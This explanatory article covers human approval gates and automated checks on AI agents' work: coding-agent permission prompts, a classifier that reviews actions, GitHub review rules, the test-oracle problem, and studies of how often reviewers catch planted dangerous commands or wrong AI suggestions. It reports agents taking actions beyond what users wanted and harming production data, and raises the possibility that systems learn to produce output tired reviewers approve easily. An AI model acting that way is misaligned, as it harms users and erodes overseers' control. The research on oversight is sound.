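# Human approval and automated checks on AI outputs: when a person should stay in the loop

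## What are approval gates and automated oracles?

An approval gate holds an AI system's output or action until a person accepts or rejects it. An automated oracle, or automated check, is a procedure that decides without a person whether an output is correct or acceptable, such as a test run, a proof checker, or a comparison with a measurement. Both check an AI system's work before anyone uses it, because the system's own report that its work is sound is weak evidence.

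With a chatbot, the approval gate is easy to overlook because a person naturally reads the answer before using it. But an AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as editing files, running commands or sending messages. Unless something makes it wait, it acts before anyone has checked what it is about to do.

### One change, from plan to release

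Coding agents have unusually explicit gates, so a code change is a good example. Suppose a booking system mishandles 29 February, and a developer asks an agent to write a function that checks whether a year is a leap year.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode in which it reads files, explores the project and writes a proposal. In most sessions, it cannot edit the source until the developer approves the plan. The developer can approve it and let the agent carry on alone, approve it but inspect each edit, or send it back. Rejecting a plan wastes little work because the agent hasn't written any code yet. Users turn down 39% of the plans they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

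Next, the agent tries to run a command, such as one that installs a date library. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The developer decides only whether this command may run on this machine, not whether the leap-year function is right. Users reject 3% of these prompts. Most commands are probably harmless, and people who see dozens of prompts a day probably stop reading them (approval fatigue), but the rejection rate alone doesn't show how much each contributes to it.

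Designers try to limit the number of approval prompts by sorting actions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules let low-risk actions through, and a person decides the rest. The sorting depends on whether anyone can undo the action and how much damage it would do if it were wrong, so deleting a production database calls for far more caution than overwriting a scratch file.

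An AI model can also answer approval prompts. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sends them to the user by default, but a setting routes eligible ones to a reviewer agent. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions extended the default to interactive sessions on every plan. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It is a model judge, meaning an AI model that decides whether an output or action is acceptable. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a simple form of escalation, which means passing a case from an automated check to a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

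Once the agent has written the function, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into the shared code. On the hosting service GitHub, automated workflows can then build the program and run its tests. By default, workflows for GitHub's own agent, Copilot, don't start until a person clicks a button. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that workflows can have access to secrets, such as the credentials for other systems. The human gate before the automated oracle is therefore there for security, not to check correctness. It also slows the work, since nobody learns whether the tests pass until somebody clicks. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this step if they accept the security risk.

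The approval gate most programmers would think of first is the one before a merge. A project can require that named automated checks pass and a set number of reviewers approve before anyone merges a change. If a developer asked Copilot for the change, that developer's own approval doesn't count, so someone else has to review it. Under the rules in GitHub's *About protected branches*, however, a required check that the system skipped counts as passed. Administrators can also bypass the rules unless the project forbids it, and an approval still counts after later changes to the code unless the project has chosen to cancel stale approvals.

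Since September 2026 the approving reviewer can also be a model. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a public preview in which administrators can authorise Copilot to give approvals that count towards the required number. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain file paths. A project that requires only one approval and turns the option on can merge a change that no second person has read.

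The last stage is release, where GitHub lets a project name up to six people or teams as reviewers, one of whom must approve before the new version goes out (*Deployments and environments*). The project can also bar whoever started the release from approving it, delay the release by up to 30 days, and let an outside monitoring service approve it automatically.

That makes five places where something may stop the change, but only the test run and the code review bear directly on whether the function gives the right answer. The plan does too if it spells out the leap-year rule. You therefore can't tell much from the number of gates about how well anyone has checked a given property. The approvals have close equivalents outside software, such as an editor signing off an article or a second person signing for a payment, but the test run mostly has none.

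### Before, during and after

All of these gates act before something happens. A person whose decision the process has to wait for is "in the loop". A person who watches the process run and can interrupt it is "on the loop". The practical difference shows when nobody is paying attention. If an in-the-loop reviewer goes to lunch, the work stops. If an on-the-loop supervisor goes to lunch, the work continues, mistakes included. (An in-the-loop reviewer who clicks "approve" without reading gets the worst of both: the work waits, and the mistakes go through anyway.)

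A person can also review outputs after they are finished, either all of them or a sample. In one Claude Code mode, for example, the agent edits files freely and the developer reads all the accumulated changes later. Sampling takes even less of the reviewer's time, but a reviewer who reads one output in twenty will miss any particular error 95% of the time. A sample is still useful for estimating how often the system goes wrong, which helps in deciding how much checking it needs. Review after the fact only makes sense where the damage is small or someone can still reverse it.

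One task can combine these. A developer who approves a plan and then switches to auto mode is in the loop for the plan and, at most, on the loop for each command that follows.

### The oracle problem

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into four parts: an input, the program, the output, and the oracle that decides whether the output is correct. The first three are usually easy to set up, but the oracle is harder. The paper's running example is a leap-year function, which is small enough to show the difficulty clearly.

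Every year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except century years that are not divisible by 400. February therefore had 29 days in 2000 and 2024, but only 28 in 1900. Suppose the agent's function checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. It gives the right answer for 2000, 2023 and 2024, so a test on those three years passes. Only a test on a year like 1900 can expose the fault, and only if the oracle has the correct answer for that year. If the agent produced the expected answer by running its own function, the test would record the mistake as the correct result.

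Testers can check a program without knowing the exact answer, and Mughal and Bilal illustrate several ways to do so on the same function. An assertion states a condition that must hold, for example that any year the function reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. A metamorphic relation states how the results of related runs should compare, for example that entering the same year twice gives the same result. The faulty function satisfies both and does not crash, so neither these checks nor a check for crashes would catch the mistake. Differential testing, which runs two programs that should agree and flags any disagreement, would catch it unless the second program has the same mistake.

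Anyone can look up the rule for leap years, but for most real programs nobody has the right answers in advance, and working them out by hand takes a lot of work. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. Formally, this is a *partial* function from observed behaviour to true or false, so it may give no verdict in some cases. The survey also defines a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but notes that it "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases".

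The best substitute is a specification, an explicit description of what an output should be or do, which people can inspect apart from the output. Often there isn't one. Barr and colleagues write that when the automated techniques are exhausted, the final source of oracle information is a person, who may know about informal expectations, norms and domain facts that nobody has written down. This is probably the best general argument for a human reviewer, but it applies only where the reviewer has that knowledge.

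Language models have since become another way to fill the gap. A model can write the oracle, for instance by turning documentation into assertions, or it can act as the oracle by judging the output directly. Just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed reach a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal sort oracles by seven sources of authority, meaning what someone would cite to defend the verdict. One of these sources is what a model learned in training.

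### When checking is cheaper than producing

Automated checks are attractive because verifying a result can take far less work than finding it. A completed Sudoku is the textbook case. Solving a hard one may take an hour of trial and error, while checking it means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, confirming that each contains every digit once, and making sure nobody has altered the original clues. A mathematical proof is similar. Finding it may take years, but if somebody writes it in a formal language, a program can confirm line by line that each step follows from earlier ones. (The program cannot confirm that the theorem is the one people cared about. Somebody has to read the statement.)

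In both cases, a checker can reach a verdict using only the output and a short list of rules. A strategy memo that recommends entering a new market can't be checked this way. A reader can verify the arithmetic and the citations, but has to redo much of the analysis to judge the recommendation. Events may settle the matter years later, but only for the option the company chose. A medical diagnosis can be even harder to check. If a doctor tells a patient that a lump is harmless and the patient never comes back, nobody finds out whether the doctor was right, and a second doctor looking at the same scan only adds another opinion. A biopsy or a return visit would show whether the diagnosis was right, at extra expense.

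How easily a claim can be checked depends on its form as well as its field. A report that a program has a security hole is easy to verify if it includes a working attack. There is no comparable evidence for a report that the program has no security holes, so checking it properly means repeating the search. Much of the work that people want to give AI systems involves both easily checked claims and claims that are hard to check. In code, for example, tests may settle whether a leap-year function handles 1900 correctly, but not whether the booking system needed that function.

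### How many errors pass a check

Three numbers describe how a check affects a stream of outputs, whether the check is a person or a program. The bad share, *p*, is the share of outputs that are bad before any check. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of bad outputs that the check stops. The false-block rate, *b*, is the share of good outputs that it stops.

Out of all outputs, a fraction p(1 − c) is bad and gets through, and a fraction (1 − p)(1 − b) is good and gets through. So the bad share among accepted outputs is

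p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

If p = 5%, c = 80% and b = 2%, then 50 of every 1,000 code changes are bad, and the check stops 40 of them and lets 10 through. It also stops 19 of the 950 good changes and accepts the other 931. Of the 941 accepted changes, 10 are bad, or about 1.1%, down from 5% before the check. Of the 59 stopped changes, 19 are good, nearly a third, so anyone reviewing them will see a lot of false alarms even though the false-block rate is only 2%.

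If the bad share before the check were 30%, the same check would leave about 8% bad among the accepted changes, so even a good check does not make up for a poor producer. Raising the false-block rate from 2% to 20% barely changes the result (1.3%), but it blocks 190 good changes instead of 19. If *c* equals *b*, as when a reviewer rejects at random, the formula returns *p*. The bad share among accepted changes then stays the same however often the reviewer rejects, so a high rejection rate does not prove that the gate works.

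Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, which means a catch rate of 100%, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, which means a false-block rate of zero. They note that a test oracle cannot, in general, be both.

The formula counts errors without weighing them, so it treats ten misspelled labels the same as ten deleted databases. It also treats *c* as fixed, although a check that stops 80% of last year's mistakes may stop fewer of the subtler ones that a better model makes. The bigger difficulty is measuring *c*, because someone must already know which outputs are bad, which is the oracle problem again. Researchers can get around this by planting known faults and counting how many the check finds, though planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. But Mughal and Bilal found that studies of model-written oracles most often score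 an oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, rather than by whether it catches faults.

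## How reliably do people catch errors when they approve AI work?

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study that measured how often people catch a dangerous command planted in Claude Code's permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was about.

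Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed 6 that a tester had stopped.

With this many testers, chance could plausibly shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. It is much less clear how well the figure describes developers at work. The testers were in an environment built for the study, and some may have realised that nothing they approved there could do much harm. A developer who sees a command that would delete her own customer records has more reason to stop, and is more likely to recognise what the command would delete. On the other hand, people are often more careful than usual when they know someone is evaluating them. On balance, 13.6% is probably too low for developers guarding their own systems. But even if those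 developers caught three times as many as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

Anthropic also sells the classifier that won. It commissioned the test, and its idea of a dangerous command is presumably the one it built into the classifier. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, compared with 11% of the planted commands. Fifty-two is a small sample, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, but planted commands may simply be easier to recognise. (Employees had refused some of those 52 actions themselves, so engineers doing their own work do catch some.)

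Each tester faced only one planted command, so we can't tell whether about one tester in seven reads every prompt and the rest read none, or whether everyone reads about one prompt in seven. If a few careful people catch all the errors, a company should find them and have them do the reviewing. If everyone's attention varies, choosing different people won't help, but adding a second reviewer might.

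The same design makes the result on fatigue harder to interpret. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is probably a large part of the drop, but the early and late figures come from different people, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may include more people who click through quickly. Anthropic doesn't report how the experimenters chose when to plant the command.

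Data from real use suggest the same thing. Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. The model looked for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, and people who choose auto mode may do different work from people who don't.

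### What an approval rate shows

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through by reflex, which the rate alone can't show. With *p*, *c* and *b* as before, the share of prompts that people reject is

pc + (1 − p)b

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who stops every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, which is more than real users approve. A reviewer who never notices danger could approve only 97%, because he rejects some harmless commands when he wants the job done another way. You can't judge from an approval rate how well someone catches dangerous commands unless you know which prompts were dangerous, so one planted dangerous command per person is more informative than millions of logged approvals.

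People's settings are better evidence that they are tired of the prompts. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or set Claude Code to stop prompting for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off. About half of command-line users have written their own rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and many of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. The approval step can't catch errors when no prompt appears, and the approval rate doesn't include those cases.

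The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users don't simply approve everything Claude Code proposes. They reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts. Developers usually review a plan only once per task, and they know better than anyone whether it describes the work they want. A permission prompt may be the fortieth of the day, and answering it means judging whether a shell command is safe. But plans are probably also unsatisfactory far more often than commands are dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of flawed plans that users catch, either. Users could reject that many plans and still miss most of the ones with a serious flaw. Measuring the catch rate would require deliberately planting flawed plans.

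### Radiologists who see a wrong suggestion

A comparable test in radiology used expert reviewers and material they handle every day. It measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

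| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column is close to a catch rate. It more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group got most of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions didn't come from a real AI system. The figures therefore don't carry over directly to a clinic. The researchers also didn't compare these ratings with readings done without AI, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the twelve mammograms may just have been hard to read, with or without AI.

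A more recent study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. For the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

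The set also included 14 healthy cases in which the tool raised a false alarm. Readers did better on these with AI, correctly clearing 39% of them compared with 21% without it. A false alarm gives the reader a specific spot to examine and dismiss, but when the tool misses a cancer, it marks nothing for her to check. The researchers draw a similar lesson in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, advising vendors to prioritize reducing missed cancers over reducing false alarms. Code reviewers probably also find it easier to catch a wrong line than a missing one. The study is small, however. Readers always did the AI-assisted reading second, and the tool was wrong in nearly half of the cases, far more often than it should be in ordinary screening.

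AI support can still help radiologists overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that they detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. Hall (2025) reports that the study had 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, and that the area under the curve, which summarises how well radiologists separate cancers from healthy cases, was 4% higher with AI. Sensitivity and specificity did not differ. These results are compatible with the other two studies, because an assistant that is usually right can raise a radiologist's average accuracy while making her worse on the cases it gets wrong, which are the cases human approval is meant to catch.

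### When adding a person makes the result worse

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. On average, the combinations performed better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

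In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what an approver does. The combination outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in their collection shows how this happens. It kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across different tasks. In telling fake hotel reviews from real ones, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. That was four points below the AI alone, so people overturned more correct AI answers than they fixed wrong ones. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes in every hundred cases. Since the interface was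 the same, a good approval screen evidently can't make up for a reviewer who doesn't know the subject.

A little algebra shows why a better AI makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share *A* of cases, and a person can overturn it. She fixes a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones, so the accuracy of the pair is

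A + (1 − A)c − Ab

A reviewer adds accuracy only if c/b is greater than A/(1 − A), where A is the AI's accuracy, c is her chance of overturning a wrong answer, and b is her chance of overturning a right one. When the AI is right 73% of the time, she must be 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The required ratio rises to 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. A reviewer whose ability stays the same can therefore start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves.

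An approval gate is more forgiving than this because its two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. Refusing a harmless command usually just leads to a retry, while approving a dangerous one can destroy a database. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where it may be worth including a person who lowers average accuracy if she prevents some rare and very harmful errors. That is a good reason to keep a reviewer only if she catches those errors, and the tester study suggests that she often won't.

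The loss also appears with newer AI systems, though not in every analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022–23. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, with 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Combinations again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of the two (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allow that second comparison. The exact figures deserve some caution because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors audited just 30 papers at each stage.

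Some losses come from trusting the AI too little. In a radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, discussed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), AI predictions did not improve average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. At an approval gate, this problem shows up as a high false-block rate rather than a low catch rate, and telling reviewers to be more suspicious would make it worse.

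### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

The radiologists in these experiments could read mammograms before the AI arrived, but a reviewer who works with AI for years may lose that kind of skill. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft, where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by for emergencies. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. Her manual skills fade through lack of use, and so does her knowledge of how the plant behaves, because people learn that by acting and seeing what happens. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal operation requires. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She also noted a concern that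 later generations of operators would not have learned the work by hand, as those of her day had.

Watching the system is no easier. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. This applies most directly to a supervisor on the loop, who watches the work without approving each step. An approval prompt stops the work until the person answers, but it can't make them think about the answer. Bainbridge noted that operators who have to keep a log can write down the numbers without noticing what they are.

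Her strongest objection is that a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. She called this an impossible task, and it is close to impossible when the only way to check a decision is to make it again. When checking an answer takes less skill than producing it, as with a Sudoku, people can catch mistakes in work they couldn't have done themselves.

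Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents and take it further, claiming that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that overseeing wears down the attention, judgement and expertise it requires. A person using an agent has to do her own job while supervising the agent, which produces more output than she can take in. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. She also practises the underlying work less, so she becomes less able to judge it. If developers then treat her approvals as a sign of success, they may train the system to produce output that a tired person finds easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues present this last step as a potential feedback loop, not one they have observed.

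The argument treats two kinds of decline as one. Attention falls within a session and should recover with rest, and the drop in the tester study is at most evidence of this short-term decline. Loss of skill takes months or years. As evidence of it, Mitchell and colleagues cite research on deskilling, an EEG study of people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' own accounts. Much of this evidence is about the effects of having AI do the work, whether or not anyone reviews it. A developer who stopped reviewing altogether would presumably lose her skills at least as fast. Testing the claim about oversight would require tracking reviewers' catch rates over months and comparing those who still do some of the work by hand with those who don't. Mitchell and colleagues report no such measurement, so their main claim is plausible but unproven.

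Mitchell and colleagues also address the objection that people may adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The difference between search engines and agents shows that the job is harder, but not that people can't learn it. Anthropic's settings data are better evidence against the objection, because they show that many users are adapting by turning the prompts off.

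Others expect better explanations and fuller logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and that no interface can fix overlong sessions or an unqualified reviewer. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI when its output came with explanations, but that analysis was exploratory and measured overall performance, not how many of the AI's mistakes people caught.

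The last objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human ratings won't achieve it if the raters prefer fluent and agreeable answers. This is a convincing answer to the claim that nobody needs to check, but it doesn't address the more modest claim that agents need checking and a tired person is the wrong checker. They recommend automated checks as a supplement, for properties that require no judgement. But Anthropic's classifier caught far more than the testers did, even though it has to judge both how much harm an action could do and whether the user agreed to it.

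### What might raise the catch rate

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies without measuring them, and the studies above test few of them directly.

Planted errors can measure attention, as the tester study shows, but measuring one person's attention takes a long time. At a catch rate near 14%, you would need about 45 planted errors to estimate a reviewer's rate to within ten percentage points, which would take roughly two months at one per working day. Planting errors may or may not also make people more attentive. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate at which a computer fails, because the operator will stop trusting it. Reviewers may also become more suspicious of everything. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that a reading list with more cancers than usual unconsciously shifts a radiologist's threshold.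 In the same way, planted errors could raise both the catch rate and the false-block rate.

Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's has better indirect support. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers working alone caught 71% of the cancers the tool had missed, but they caught 39% when they used the tool. If they had written down a first verdict and looked again whenever the tool disagreed, many of the cancers they caught only when working alone might have stayed under discussion. Many false alarms would have too, since the same readers cleared few of the difficult healthy cases unaided. Reviewers may also abandon the view they wrote down. The radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* rated mammograms first and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed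 out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. For code, forming a full view first would mean writing the program, so a reviewer might instead note which files a change should touch before reading it.

Breaks can't help much in that setting, because testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They should help a little if fatigue explains why testers caught fewer later on.

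The remedy researchers recommend most readily is accountability. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that automation bias can decrease when users feel responsible for their own decisions. Gommers, who worked on the 2025 study that found an overall benefit, gives similar advice in an RSNA press release, but neither of their studies tested this. The idea is reasonable. The testers in Anthropic's study had little at stake, so accountability might be part of the difference between them and an engineer who will have to repair the damage. Dratsch also suggests showing how probable each AI output is, but in the 2024 meta-analysis, displaying the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

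Choosing reviewers who know the subject has more support in these studies than any other change, though none of the studies assigned expertise at random. People corrected most of the AI's mistakes on birds, a task they were good at. They weren't good at judging hotel reviews, and did more harm than good there. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still erred in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

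## How much AI output can people review?

Even a reviewer who knows the subject can read only so much in a day. AI tools have made code much faster to write, but people still read it at about the same speed as before. The most detailed record of the effects comes from a software company that set out to double its output.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and didn't limit their use, so conditions for increasing output with AI were unusually good. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in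 early 2025.

Because the number of active developers had grown too, the company's total volume of changes reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If these shares cover the same months as the volume figures, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, 11 of which had no human review, there were 310 in April 2026, about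 99 of which had none.

A reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment, perhaps because they found nothing to say or because the AI reviewer had already dealt with the small faults that people used to comment on. People also scrutinized AI-written code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Still, the overall pattern is roughly what you would expect if each reviewer has a fixed amount of time for careful reading and the load doubles.

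Waiting times for pull requests with human comments also rose. Before the surge, the slowest tenth took more than 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Waiting times across all pull requests recovered, but He and colleagues attribute this to the company sending fewer changes through careful review.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) compared pull requests at 224 organisations in early 2024 with those in the three quarters to June 2026. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use still had a formal human review. The rate for those with AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappears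 when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Accounts that submit in bulk had the lowest review rate, at under 30% by one count and about 40% by another, down from about half in early 2024.

Human comments per thousand lines fell much further, to 46% of their early-2024 level for code without detectable AI use and 36% for code with it. Since there was nearly three times as much code, the total number of comments would be roughly between unchanged and 30% higher. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with a pooled rate. As at He and colleagues' company, people seem to have written about as many comments as before, spread over far more code.

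People who review vulnerability reports face the same pressure as code reviewers. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, ended its bug bounty programme in January 2026. According to Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, AI-generated vulnerability reports had taken up a lot of its maintainers' attention and produced few useful findings. The same thing can happen wherever AI makes something easy to write and a person still has to read it, as with grant applications or legal filings, which lack the tests that do some of the checking in software.

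### Why flat revert rates prove little

As human review decreased, the share of the company's pull requests that reversed an earlier one fell slightly. Developers opened more pull requests for bug fixes after merging AI-written changes than after merging other changes, but they also opened more for new features, by almost the same margin. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is hard to conclude more than that.

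A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change entirely. People fix many faults with a follow-up change instead. Other faults go unnoticed. A leap-year function that mishandles 1900, for example, could stay in the code for years, and people who no longer read the code have fewer chances to notice it. Revert counts also leave out code that works today but will be hard to change later.

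Even if the share of bad changes stays the same, their number also grows with output. A company that ships 3.1 times as many changes ships 3.1 times as many bad ones. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was making 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes, while pull requests overall grew 1.8 times. Developers might have been catching up on old bugs or fixing new ones, but He and colleagues can't tell which because they had no access to the company's issue tracker.

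Reverts would also have stayed flat if the lost human reviews had never caught much, or if the AI reviewers were catching as much as people used to. Both are plausible, given how few planted commands the testers in Anthropic's study stopped. To find out, the company could trace each serious fault to the change that caused it and check who reviewed that change, or plant faults to test both human and AI review.

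### Does AI review lighten the load?

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 others. Although AI reviewed 84% of pull requests, 56% of the respondents who could compare said that keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 22% said it had become easier.

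Newman and colleagues tested whether people who used AI for review, or saw more of its comments, had less trouble keeping up, and found that they did not on any of the four measures. Those who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, probably because overloaded people are more likely to seek help. One interviewee built a review agent because he could otherwise have spent eight hours a day on reviews.

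In the survey, 78% of respondents said AI review had improved the quality of their reviews, while 4% said quality had fallen. Asked about speed, 68% said it had made them faster and 11% said it had made them slower. Reviewers who work faster can still fall behind if pull requests arrive more quickly than they can review them.

AI review may even create more work for people. Xu and colleagues studied GitHub's Copilot Reviewer by comparing 689 open-source maintainers who began using it with others who hadn't yet. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and left about 14% more comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster, but those from bots merged more slowly. Quick automated feedback makes it easier to submit code, and a person still has to decide whether to merge it. The tool may not have caused these changes, because maintainers chose when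 to adopt it and may have done so just as their projects got busier. The surge in human submissions also faded after the first month, and nearly all the bots were rule-based rather than AI agents.

In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this because AI had dealt with the small faults and left them the interesting questions. Others no longer had time to read line by line.

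Reviewers have trouble judging what a change is meant to do when its author doesn't know either. Among respondents, 49% said authors were unable to explain or justify a change more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. Reviewers used to go easier on colleagues with a good record, but one interviewee said he now has to read everything as if an intern had written it. Another said authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". Some 56% of respondents found reviewing more draining than before, and 47% said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, while 19% said less often.

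However, more than twice as many respondents said that missing context in descriptions had become rarer as said it had become more common. These results are self-reported and come from one company. The response rate was 9%, so people with complaints about reviewing may be overrepresented.

How much a person can review also depends on what comes with the work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reviewability from correctness. A correct change can be hard to review if it comes with no reason, no evidence of testing and nobody to maintain it, while an unfinished change can be easy to review if its author explains what it is for and where it might fail. When the author leaves this information out, the reviewer has to reconstruct it. This probably explains why respondents at Newman and colleagues' company most often picked the remedies of expecting authors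 to review their own changes before asking anyone else and having them explain what they intended. Both remedies return work to the author, but nobody measured whether either one works.

### The dispute over human code review

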